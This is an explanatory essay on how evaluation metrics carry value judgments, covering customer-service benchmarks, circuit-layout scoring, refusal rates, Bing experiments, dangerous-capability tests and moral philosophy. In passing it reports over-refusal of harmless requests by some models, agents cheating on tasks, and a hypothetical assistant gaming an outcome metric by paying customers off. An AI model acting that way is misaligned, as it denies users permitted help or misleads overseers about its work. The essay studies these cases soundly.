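# Evaluation Metrics as Value Judgments: Describing a System, Scoring a Solution, and When a Metric Is Imperfect

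## Measuring a property and scoring a solution

An evaluation metric is a rule that assigns a number to a system or its output. A weather service computes how far its forecasts missed yesterday's temperatures. A search company counts how many of its top ten results were on topic, and an AI laboratory computes the percentage of exam questions that its latest model answered correctly. People use some of these numbers only to describe a system. They use others to say that one system is better than another, and then to choose a product or decide which version of a model to keep. Calling one system better is a value judgment that people have to add, because the calculation does not include it.

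### Two customer-service assistants

Suppose a company tests two automated assistants, A and B, on 1,000 customer problems each. A's replies average 80 words and B's average 50. These averages don't show which assistant the company should keep, because an 80-word reply might be thorough or padded, and a 50-word reply might be concise or leave out what the customer needed. The company then finds that A solved 620 of its problems and B solved 710. Most people will conclude from this that B is better, probably without noticing that they have made a judgment.

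Both numbers are equally simple to calculate. Anyone with the log of conversations could check the average length and, given a rule for what counts as solved, the count. But the company runs assistants to solve customers' problems, not to produce words, so only a higher count is more of what it wanted.

A *metric* is any rule that assigns a number to a system or its output, such as average reply length or the share of problems solved. A *descriptive metric* is one that someone reports as a fact about a system, without claiming that more or less of it is better. A *score* is a metric that someone offers with the claim that a higher value means a better solution to a stated problem. Errors and costs count with the sign reversed, so a smaller error is a higher score. The *problem* is what people want the system to achieve, for whom and under what conditions. A *solution* is a system, or one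 of its outputs, considered as an attempt at the problem, and *solution quality* is how well it solves the problem, regardless of any metric's value. A *ranking* is the order, from better to worse, in which a metric places a set of solutions, such as B above A.

A metric becomes a score when someone claims that it shows which solution is better, so the same formula can be used to describe a system or to score it. The share of problems solved is a descriptive metric when a manager uses it only to estimate how many customers will need a human tomorrow. Reply length becomes a score if a company sends its replies by text message, pays by the word and claims that the assistant with shorter replies is the better buy. A score can also be wrong about quality, which is roughly what people mean by an imperfect metric, but even a score that was always right would depend on someone's claim that it measures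 quality.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,500 complaint scenarios in which one language model plays the service agent and another plays an annoyed customer. They report the average number of words per turn for seven models and how often the customer agreed to a resolution. Because a customer can agree to a poor resolution, they also had an AI judge rate each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how fitting the outcome was, and they averaged the ratings.

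| Model | Words per turn | Customer agreed (airline complaints) | Quality rating (airline complaints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 78% | 2.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.6 | 92% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5 | 61.7 | 95% | 3.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.7 | 53% | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.8 | 86% | 2.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4 | 61% | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.2 | 71% | 2.42 |

Reply length does not predict the other columns in the table, and Ng and colleagues warn that longer replies do not necessarily mean progress towards a resolution. Agreement and quality could each serve as a score, but they rank the models differently. In all five industries that the benchmark covers, Llama 3.3 70B won agreement more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash but got a lower quality rating. The two models tied on quality when four AI judges rescored a set of conversations, so the disagreement may be milder than the table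 suggests. Which model handles complaints better depends partly on whether the company needs to get complaints closed or to treat people well while closing them.

Some researchers write this separation into the instructions for their judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI judges, has them compare pairs of responses on 87 characteristics, one at a time. Picking response A means only that A has more of the named characteristic, and A may still be the worse response.

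### What a score needs beyond a measurement

To turn a measurement into a score, someone has to supply a stated problem, a direction and a rule for comparing solutions.

The problem is the part that people most often leave unstated, because a phrase like "problems solved" seems to specify it, though it doesn't quite. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a checklist for auditing calls, with an item on whether the agent resolved the customer's issue. The checklist classes this item as objective and requires that the agent provide a resolution or full clarification by the end of the call, and that the customer acknowledge it before the call ends, for instance with "okay" or "thanks". Under a literal reading, an issue is unresolved if the customer gets a refund and hangs up without a word, but resolved if the customer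 says "alright" to an explanation that proves wrong the next morning. The rule is sensible for an auditor who has only the recording. A company that cares whether people have to call again within a week would need another rule, and under that rule A might beat B.

The problem statement also has to specify for whom a solution should be better. Ng and colleagues simulated airline complaints in which GPT-5 offered customers an average of $91 in goodwill compensation and DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered an average of $70. The airline and the passenger may well disagree about which average is better.

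When nobody states the problem, readers tend to infer it from the metric. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark whose main metric is running time, which implies that the purpose is to find the fastest hardware or implementation. If the main metric is accuracy, the implied purpose is good prediction. However, the purpose should come first and determine the choice of metric.

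The direction specifies whether higher or lower values of a quantity count as better. Machine-learning papers often show it in their results tables as an arrow beside the column heading, such as ↑ for accuracy or ↓ for error. The arrow is the only mark in the table that records a judgment about what is better, and that judgment cannot be derived from the measurements.

Programmers have also had to specify whether higher or lower values are better, because software cannot infer this from the values themselves. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* explains that every "scorer" in this machine-learning library follows the convention that higher values are better. The library therefore reverses the sign of errors, and the mean squared error appears as "neg_mean_squared_error". A programmer who adds a new error measure has to set an option called "greater_is_better" to false, or the library will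 rank the worst model highest. Lightning AI's *Implementing a Metric*, a guide to another library, lists a similar attribute, "higher_is_better", among those that a programmer may want to set, but notes that a metric works without any of them. For some quantities, the best value lies somewhere in the middle.

The last part is the rule for comparing solutions. For the two assistants, the higher share wins, but only under certain conditions. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* allows a ranking only where the measurements come from similar circumstances and constraints. If A had received the billing disputes and B the forgotten passwords, 620 and 710 could not be used to rank them. The rule must also set how large a difference has to be to count. In the table above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads GPT-5 on quality by 0.07 points. When Ng and colleagues ran the same simulations five times, each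 of these models' ratings typically varied by about 0.05 from run to run, so a careful rule would treat the two models as tied.

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) argues that all evaluation metrics involve choices. It is responding to a version of the objection that whether a system did its job is a plain fact, and that contestable judgments enter only when evaluators grade how it behaved. A metric that looks only at outcomes can seem neutral while permitting manipulative or wasteful behaviour that still reaches the goal. For example, an assistant that paid every customer $200 to drop their complaint would score very well on problems solved. The reply seems right, though some choices are more contestable than others. It is much easier to agree on whether a refund arrived than on whether an agent was considerate. That is a decent reason to prefer outcome metrics where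 they fit the problem, but evaluators still have to give that reason.

### Where researchers have put the line

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to evaluate the explanations that AI systems give users for their outputs. Near the end, it distinguishes measures from metrics with a surgical example. A specialist in carpal tunnel surgery, a routine wrist operation, might well be in trouble with a success rate below 90 percent, while a spinal surgeon with a rate of 90 percent would count as a miracle worker. Both surgeons are measured on the same scale, but people apply different thresholds to it, and Hoffman and colleagues call that threshold the metric. They conclude, "Metrics come from policy," because the definition of a measure tells people how to take the measurement but not how to interpret it.

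Their "measure" is roughly what this section has called a metric, and their "metric" is a pass mark. Only the pass mark differs between the two surgeons. More success is better for both, because the word "success" implies a direction before anyone sets a threshold. The example therefore leaves out an earlier policy decision, the hospital's choice of which results of an operation to count as successes.

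Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024), drawing on their experience of measuring large search engines, claim in *What Matters in a Measure?* that "choosing a metric locks in one's definition of a good system". In the usual procedure they describe, a team samples queries and collects the engine's results, assessors label each result for quality, and a formula turns the labels into one number, which the team then tests for a real difference. They note that the labelling scheme includes value judgments about what makes a result good, such as whether it is on topic, recent, authoritative or easy to read. Because these judgments enter before the formula is applied, a reader who inspects only the formula will see just averages and logarithms, and may conclude that the whole evaluation is objective.

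Some history supports Thomas and colleagues' use of "locks in", though the phrase may seem too strong because a company can always change its metric. TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, has historically rewarded systems for returning on-topic documents but not for considering credibility or reading level. Researchers there produced better models of topic and did little work on credibility. Thomas and colleagues also insist that the metric is not the goal, and compare it to a chef who inspects each plate before it leaves the kitchen. The chef can check that the ice cream is chocolate and the plate is the right size, but can't see from the kitchen whether the restaurant has achieved its goal of a happy customer who pays and comes back.

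More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, define criteria and metrics separately. "Evaluation criteria" are the aspects of an output that make it correct, appropriate or high-quality, such as fluency or logical coherence. A metric is a mathematical function that quantifies one of these criteria. They warn that practitioners who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the goal. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this confusion from earlier interviews, in which practitioners who were asked about their quality goals talked about perplexity, a metric for how well a model predicts text.

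Van der Maden and colleagues call the thing worth assessing a "construct". One of their examples is helpfulness, and they note that task completion, satisfaction scores and quality ratings would each capture a different aspect of it. They use "criteria" only for thresholds, such as requiring a classifier to reach 0.95 on a standard accuracy measure, and they say that setting a threshold "embeds values". Carro and colleagues use "criterion" to mean an aspect of quality, so readers of this literature have to check which meaning an author intends.

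### Facts, values and three common statistics

Philosophers call the general version of this division the fact–value distinction, which separates statements about how things are from statements about what is good, bad or worth doing. On the usual view, purely factual statements never entail a statement of value, though some philosophers dispute this.

The mean is one of three statistics very often used to describe a system. It is the sum of a set of numbers divided by how many there are. A's mean reply length of 80 words is its total word count divided by its number of replies, and there may well be no reply of exactly 80 words.

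A correlation coefficient, $r$, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is near 1 when they rise together along the line, near −1 when one falls as the other rises, and near 0 when there is no straight-line pattern.

A regression slope is the average change in one quantity that goes with a one-unit change in another, along the best-fitting straight line. The best-fitting line is normally the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the data points to the line.

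The documentation of TorchMetrics, the library that Lightning AI's guide covers, has a four-point example that serves for both the correlation and the slope. A model predicts the values 2.5, 0, 2 and 8, and the true values turn out to be 3, −0.5, 2 and 7. Write $x$ for the predictions and $y$ for the true values, with means $\bar{x} = 3.125$ and $\bar{y} = 2.875$. The formula for the correlation, which PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.regression.pearson_correlation* gives with an added guard against division by zero, is

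$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{31.56}{\sqrt{35.19 \times 29.19}} \approx 0.985.$$

The slope of the true values on the predictions has the same numerator and a simpler denominator:

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{31.56}{35.19} \approx 0.897.$$

The true value rises by about 0.9, on average, for each one-unit increase in the model's prediction. Swapping the two quantities leaves the correlation at 0.985 but changes the slope to 1.08, because the slope depends on which quantity increases by one unit.

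TorchMetrics leaves the direction of this metric blank, with the comment "both -1 and 1 are optimal", so 0.985 is not in itself a high mark. Slopes should not be read as marks either. Ng and colleagues regressed their quality ratings on the logarithm of the number of words the agent wrote, adjusting for differences between agents and between scenarios, and got a slope of −0.285. If the logarithm is the natural one, twice as many words from the agent went with a rating about 0.2 points lower on the five-point scale. Each rating is a score, but the slope describes how ratings vary with word count, and Ng and colleagues used it to check that their AI judge was not rewarding padding.

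## How a quantity acquires a better direction

Scores usually treat either higher or lower values as better. But people who design scores also use targets and cut-offs, and they leave out some quantities because no value is better than another.

### Up, down, a target, enough, or neither

Circuit design needs all five. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on laying out finished circuits. An agent receives a list of transistors and their connections and has to draw the shapes that a factory would print on silicon. A layout that breaks the manufacturing rules, departs from the circuit or fails in simulation scores zero. Any other layout scores up to 100 for its electrical performance and area.

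More bandwidth is better because it lets an amplifier handle faster signals, and less delay is better. An operating point, such as the voltage at which part of a circuit should rest, has a target value, and a layout loses credit for missing it on either side. A smaller area is better down to a stated target, and a layout below the target gains nothing more. Neither a tall nor a wide layout is better, because the scoring formula has no term for proportions, although a customer with a narrow gap to fill might want to add one. Some statistical measures also have targets, such as the calibration slope, a check on a model's predictions whose ideal value is 1.

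Li and colleagues turn each electrical measurement $x$ into a credit by comparing it with an anchor $a$, the value that earns full credit. A scale $s$ sets how fast the credit falls. The table applies five of their functions to an invented example with an anchor of 10 and a scale of 2.

| What counts as better | Credit | $x=8$ | $x=10$ | $x=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | $\frac{x+s}{a+s}$ | 0.83 | 1 | 1 (capped from 1.17) |
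| Lower | $\frac{a+s}{x+s}$ | 1 (capped from 1.20) | 1 | 0.86 |
| On target | $\frac{1}{1+\lvert x-a\rvert/s}$ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Not above the anchor | $\frac{s}{s+\max(0,\,x-a)}$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Not below the anchor | $\frac{s}{s+\max(0,\,a-x)}$ | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

A measurement of 12 can score 1, 0.86 or 0.50, depending on the function. Two of the functions penalize high values, but they give 12 different scores. Li and colleagues also cap every credit at 1, so even when higher is better, values beyond the anchor earn nothing extra. A circuit with twice the required bandwidth gets no more credit than one that just meets the requirement. An arrow in a column heading would show neither the cap nor how heavily each function penalizes a given value.

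### Choosing the target and the penalty

The simplest way to turn a raw quantity $x$ into a score with a target $t$ is

$$\text{score} = -|x - t|,$$

where the vertical bars mean the distance between the two numbers, whichever is larger. The score is 0 when $x$ hits the target and negative everywhere else.

The two customer-service assistants averaged 80 words per reply (A) and 50 words (B). With a target of 60 words, A scores −20 and B scores −10, so B wins. With a target of 70, the same averages give A −10 and B −20, so A wins. Counting words more precisely wouldn't help anyone choose between the targets, but other data might. The company could find the length at which customers report the most satisfaction, but it would first have to decide that satisfaction is what it wants from replies.

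The penalty also needs a reason. The formula above penalizes ten extra words as much as ten missing ones. A company that worries more about missing instructions than about padding could count each missing word three times. With the target at 60, B would then score −30, below A's −20.

Even a symmetrical penalty can take different shapes. Suppose the target is again 60 words, and one assistant writes replies of 40 and 80 words while another writes replies of 60 and 95. The first misses by 20 words each time. The second misses by 0 and 35, an average of 17.5, so it does better on average distance. If the company squares each miss before averaging, the first assistant does better, with 400 against 612.5. Squaring makes sense if one very long reply does more harm than several slightly long ones, which depends on the customers and can't be determined from the word counts.

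Li and colleagues' "on target" function orders single measurements just as $-|x-t|$ does. Because they multiply the credits together, it also fixes how much a miss lowers the score relative to faults elsewhere in the layout. The scale $s$ is the size of the miss that halves the credit. The anchor is an engineering target where the task has one, and otherwise the value they measure by simulating the supplied circuit before layout. The simulated value comes from data, but using it as the standard is a judgment. It seems a sensible one, since the wires in a real layout add resistance and capacitance that the circuit on paper lacks.

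One of Li and colleagues' tasks, a five-transistor amplifier, shows how much a target can matter. The target area was 240 square micrometres, and area made up a quarter of the score. GPT-6.1 Sol's layout measured 239.38 and GPT-6 Astra's 225.86, so both got full credit for area. Sol won by 95.54 to 94.11 because its electrical performance was better. If they had let area credit rise above 1 and changed nothing else, Sol's lead would have shrunk from 1.43 points to about 0.05. Lowering the target to 220 would have had almost the same effect. The cap is right for a customer who has a slot of 240 square micrometres to fill, but a manufacturer that pays for silicon by area could reasonably object to it.

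### Four tests for a score

One way to check whether a quantity has a better direction is to imagine it at its extreme and ask whether that would be a perfect solution. A count of a spelling checker's mistakes passes this test, because a checker that caught every error and raised no false alarms would be perfect. Measures of social division fail it. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) proposes that social media platforms favour posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. The paper aims to reduce division, but stresses that this doesn't mean eliminating conflict or making everyone believe the same things. A society with no disagreement would therefore get the best possible score on a simple disagreement index without being the paper's goal. Less disagreement than today might still be an improvement, so a measure that fails the test can have a usable direction over part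 of its range.

A trivial solution can also sometimes get the best value on a metric. *Recall* is the share of the cases a system should flag that it does flag. A spam filter that flags every message has 100% recall but is useless. The same problem affects quantities that people want to minimize. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, lists the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks and labels it "lower is better". An agent that never attempted anything would score a perfect 0%. Less cheating is surely better, but a buyer would also need a measure of how much work the agent did.

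For some quantities, whether higher or lower is better depends on the user's purpose. A billing department wants short phone calls, while a helpline for lonely people may want long ones, even if both measure call length correctly.

Finally, a direction may hold only when other things are equal. Li and colleagues divide the number of tokens (the word fragments a model writes) by the points it earns, so a lower ratio means less output for the same score. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol got almost identical average scores, 66.92 and 67.01. Astra looks more efficient because it needed 1,464 tokens per point against Sol's 2,157, but it cost $28.19 per task against Sol's $7.19. Nearly every score has this limitation in some way, which is a reason to state the conditions rather than discard the score.

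### Equal refusal rates, unequal assistants

Safety reports often mention how many requests an AI assistant refuses. Suppose 20 out of 100 requests are harmful and should be refused. Assistant C refuses exactly those 20. Assistant D refuses 20 harmless requests and answers the rest, including all the harmful ones.

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful requests refused | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
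| Harmless requests answered | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Requests handled correctly | 100 | 60 |

The refusal rate fails the tests. An assistant can reach either extreme without skill, but refusing everything makes it useless and refusing nothing makes it unsafe. Setting a target of 20%, the share of requests that deserve a refusal, doesn't solve the problem, because both assistants hit it exactly. An assistant that refused the 20 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones would handle 90 correctly, yet it would miss the target by ten points while D got full marks. No choice of $t$ can fix this, because the refusal rate doesn't record which requests the assistant refused.

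Evaluators recover that information by deciding what the right response to each request is. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scores a refusal as a pass if the request is harmful and a fail if it is harmless. The Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. In one stage of safety training, correct refusals rose by 8.3% in relative terms while correct answers fell by 10.5%, and the next stage partly reversed both changes. The overall refusal rate would have risen and then fallen, without showing that each stage improved one score and worsened the other.

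Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, did something similar for biology. Of their 542 prompts, a model should refuse 398 when an ordinary user sends them and answer the other 144. Among 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on refusing, at 96.4%, and lowest on answering, at 76.3%. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused, and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The ideal refusal rate on this benchmark is 73% (398 of 542). That rate would be far too high in ordinary use, where most questions about biology are harmless, so even a target refusal rate would need to be reset for each new mix of requests.

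Keeping the scores separate is useful when models change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), an update from the biosecurity group that built the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the others. Over roughly a month, Grok 4.7's correct refusals fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Across all 542 prompts, the refusal rate fell by about five points for Opus and between six and seven for Grok, although the change was mostly an improvement for Opus and mostly a deterioration for Grok.

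Somebody still has to sort the requests, and whether a model should refuse one can depend on who is asking. Marshall and colleagues put 149 of the 398 prompts in a middle tier of research with notable potential for misuse. They would have models refuse these prompts from the general public but make the information available to verified scientists. For a model sold only to vetted virology laboratories, more refusals in this tier would be worse.

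### When worse search results raised the numbers

During an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug caused some users to see very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that two of the company's main metrics rose: distinct queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

People searched more because they didn't find what they wanted the first time, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked more relevant beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers leave. Microsoft's executives had two long-term goals for Bing, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Both are reasonable over several years, but if the team had used the short-term versions to decide which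 changes to keep, it would have had a reason to make the search engine worse.

The team found the trouble by splitting the number of queries into its parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. If 100 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, they make 2,000 queries. That total rises 10%, to 2,200, if they come back more often and have 11 sessions each, which is probably good news. It rises by the same amount if they still have 10 sessions but need an average of 2.2 queries in each, which is probably bad news.

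The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare two versions. A drop in queries per session is good only if people complete their tasks, because the number also falls when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues preferred sessions per user, which they argued should go up because satisfied users come back more often. They made it a key component of the criterion Bing used to judge its experiments, and advised against using revenue per user unless measures of this kind held steady.

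Sessions per user is still a proxy. Someone who gets a wrong answer, realizes it hours later and searches again has added a session. Kohavi and colleagues say they would rather have counted tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. Sessions per user still does much better than total queries on the trivial-solution test, because it is hard to think of an easy way to keep people returning for weeks by frustrating them. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had warned against criteria that a team can improve by "doing something clearly 'wrong' from a business perspective".

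### One result, read in opposite directions

At Bing, almost everyone could agree that the results had got worse. Agreement is harder to reach about dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether an AI model has abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Scientists and engineers also want many of those abilities from the model.

Reflection AI gave Beam ten DNA sequences to split into shorter fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82.1%, and came eleventh of 13 models, three of which scored 100%. Reflection AI describes this ability as foundational to legitimate research, but also describes the test as a measure of risk, since a model that automates the work could reduce the expertise needed to prepare genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. Beam's low rank is therefore a poor result to a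 biologist choosing a model and a mildly reassuring one to a risk assessor.

The positions reverse on another test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. Beam came first with 61%. According to SecureBio, which supplied the human comparison, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas. A vaccine researcher would welcome the 61%. A risk assessor would be more worried by it than by any other model's result, though only slightly, because the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other.

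The assessor can't get a good safety score just by reversing the sign of the user's score. Beam's five failures on the fragment test were four faulty designs and one refusal. All five are wasted attempts for the biologist, but to the assessor the faulty designs suggest a limit to what the model can do, while the refusal suggests an ability behind a safeguard that somebody might get round. Beam also solved all ten sequences at least once in three tries. That 100% may matter more to the assessor than the 82.1%, since a person with bad intentions can try again. A model that knew no biology would get the best possible reversed score, which is another case of the trivial-solution problem.

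Reflection AI doesn't treat every extra point as extra danger either. It rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning roughly that the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable models that people can already download. On this view, a score of 61% is of little concern when those models score 60%. This is partly right, because withholding one model does little good if an equivalent is freely available. But if a series of developers each went one point beyond the last, each could truthfully report a negligible increase. The assessor would then also need a fixed limit.

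Readers can often tell from the heading above a test whether a higher or lower score is better. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists medicinal chemistry and genomics under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations", and virology troubleshooting under "Preparedness Evaluations", where the company assesses severe risks. Other tests would fit under either heading. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model predicts which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI says it uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers decide what to investigate, which makes a high score sound desirable. For a second test, of inventing new methods in computational biology, OpenAI raises the concern that scientific creativity could open up routes to threats that are hard to anticipate.

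Developers sometimes act on both readings at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the company's strongest results so far on cybersecurity tests. Because of those results, Anthropic set a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and accepted that it would block some harmless requests. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, which does worse on most of these tests, so a programmer with a harmless security question might get an answer from Opus 5 and a refusal from Fable 5.1.

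## What kind of judgment "higher is better" expresses

A biologist and a risk assessor can agree that the Beam model answered 61% of a set of virology questions correctly and still disagree about whether 70% would have been better. In the 1950s and early 1960s, several philosophers studied this kind of disagreement. They asked what calling a thing good adds to a description of it, and whether anyone can check what it adds. Their examples were apples, knives, burglars and anaemic animals, but their distinctions also apply to evaluation metrics.

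### Grades and the features behind them

J. O. Urmson's article "On Grading" (1950) compares the word "good" to the labels that professional graders put on produce. A sorter grades an apple "super" because it meets certain criteria of size, ripeness and colour. Urmson thought that "good" has the same sense for apples, guns and cricketers, while the criteria differ. Most disputes about whether something is good are therefore easy to settle, because the two sides share the criteria and disagree only about whether the thing meets them. Blanshard's *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* (1961) discusses the article critically.

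British apples really had such grades. Hansard (1959), the record of debates in Parliament, lists the ones used before the war: Super, Extra Fancy, Fancy and Domestic. A member of Parliament had asked the agriculture minister to consider discontinuing the Super grade. Measuring more apples wouldn't have settled whether to drop it, though it might have given the minister a reason to, for instance if hardly any fruit qualified.

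Urmson saw that people who disagree about the criteria are in a harder position. They can't grade rival moral codes by moral criteria, since those are what they disagree about. He suggested that they could still ask which code is more enlightened, and he expected nearly everyone to accept health, wealth and happiness as signs of enlightenment. Blanshard found this position unstable because Urmson also held that calling something "good" is an act of choice, which can't be true or false. If so, Blanshard argued, picking the criteria must be one too, and it is hard to see how reasons could support either. Blanshard allowed that he might have misread Urmson's brief outline. But the objection matters for benchmarks, because their designers give reasons for their criteria and expect other people to find those reasons convincing.

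R. M. Hare gave the best-known version of the distinction. He held that the evaluative meaning of "good" is always to commend, while its descriptive meaning, the information it conveys about a thing, varies with the kind of thing being described. *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, a commentary by Moral Apologetics, uses the example of a knife. Someone who commends a knife for being sharp endorses the principle that sharp knives are good, and Hare called such an endorsement a "decision of principle".

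Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, divides the grounds of a decision into a principle of conduct and a statement of what a person would in fact be doing. The company with two customer-service assistants could set out its decision like this:

1. Keep whichever assistant solves more customers' problems.
2. Assistant B solved 710 out of 1,000, and assistant A solved 620.
3. So keep B.

The second line by itself is not an instruction to the company. Hare held that no imperative follows from factual statements alone. On this analysis, the upward arrow beside "problems solved" in a results table is shorthand for the first line.

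Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, objected that people can't simply decide what the criteria are. This seems right about knives. A cook who decided to call blunt knives good would be confused, or would want them for something other than cutting.

### Good as what?

Peter Geach thought the explanation lay in the grammar of "good". *Good and Evil* (Geach, 1956) begins by contrasting "a red car" with "a good car". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. Nobody could learn that something is a good car by combining one person's knowledge that it is good with another's that it is a car. "Good" works more like "big". A big flea isn't a big animal, because the standard for "big" depends on the noun, and so does the standard for "good". Geach concluded that "there is no such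 thing as being just good or bad".

Geach argued that calling something good describes it, if the noun is specific enough. Someone who doesn't know that a hygrometer measures humidity doesn't yet know what "a good hygrometer" means. He compared "good" with "the square of". The number 7 has exactly one square, even though no single multiplier turns every number into its square. Similarly, what makes a good hygrometer doesn't depend on anyone's taste, even though no single description fits all good things. The speaker doesn't have to commend anything either, since a person who calls someone a good burglar is probably not recommending burglary.

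When someone claims that one AI model is better than another, the word "model" does very little to set a standard, because it describes how people built the system and not what they want from it. Geach thought "event" was similarly empty. He wrote that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but that it made no sense to ask whether it was a good event. "A good spam filter" makes much more sense than "a good model". When the noun doesn't provide enough of a standard, a problem statement has to provide it.

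Some nouns only partly determine what counts as a good instance. Geach admitted that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "hygrometer" to "good hygrometer", though he thought it was possible. "Customer-service assistant" is somewhere in between. The phrase implies that the assistant should deal with complaints, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should offer an angry passenger $70 or $91.

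Hare and Geach disagreed about whether "good" mainly commends or mainly describes. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for interpreting a metric, because Geach agreed that calling something a good hygrometer normally affects someone's choice only if they want a hygrometer. So even if a hygrometer's quality is a matter of fact, a buyer still needs a reason to want one.

### Anaemia and two kinds of value judgment

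The American philosopher Ernest Nagel separated these two matters more clearly than either of them. In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, Nagel (1961) responded to people who thought that social science, unlike natural science, could never be free of value judgments. He argued that they were using "value judgment" in two senses, which he illustrated with an example from biology.

An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, which makes it less able to keep a steady body temperature. The normal number is a little vague because it varies with age, altitude and other factors, so an investigator has to judge whether the evidence shows that a particular animal is anaemic, and perhaps how severely. Nagel called this a *characterizing* value judgment, an estimate of how far something meets a recognized standard. The investigator might also think anaemia is bad and be sorry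 that the animal has it. Nagel called that an *appraising* value judgment, because it expresses approval or disapproval.

Only one of these judgments depends on the other. To consistently deplore an animal's anaemia, an investigator must first judge that the animal is anaemic. But she can make that judgment without deploring the anaemia, and may be pleased if she needs anaemic animals to test a treatment.

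"Higher is better" can express either judgment, and people usually use it for both at once. "This model meets the standard better" is a characterizing judgment, which other people can check by running the test again, rereading the answers and arguing about the borderline cases. "This standard is the one to meet" is an appraising judgment, which needs a reason about ends rather than another run of the test. The company might say that it runs assistants so that customers don't spend a morning sorting out a wrong bill, and that a count of solved problems tracks this goal more closely than a count of words. Measurement can test only the claim about the count, which someone could dispute by showing that "solved" problems often come back. Someone could also dispute the goal by saying that the company should mainly want to cut costs.

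Nagel noticed that natural scientists combine the two judgments too. A physicist who calls a pump inefficient both describes its performance and disapproves of it. Nagel thought people could always separate the two judgments in principle, but he admitted that the rewording would often be too clumsy to be worthwhile.

### Is a score for a stated problem just a fact?

If the only real value judgment is the choice of standard, a score might seem to stop being a value judgment once someone has stated the problem. Nagel's reasoning gives this some support. He imagines a man who urgently needs a car and can borrow the money from a bank or from friends, but prefers the bank because he dislikes owing favours. His dislike explains his choice, but it doesn't affect whether either loan would pay for the car. Nagel concluded that statements about which means achieve a given end are value-free.

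When people have fixed both the end and the test, someone who hates the end can still accept the result. A bank's head of security could accurately rank burglars by skill. The risk assessor in the Beam example can say that one model is better than another at troubleshooting virology experiments while wishing that neither were any good at it. Such a ranking is still a value judgment in Nagel's characterizing sense, but it doesn't involve approval.

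Nagel's example shows that "a bank loan would pay for the car" is a fact, but not that "the bank loan is the better solution" is one. Both loans achieve the stated end, so that end gives no basis for ranking them. To rank the bank loan first, the man has to bring in his dislike of owing favours, and somebody who cared more about interest payments would reverse the order.

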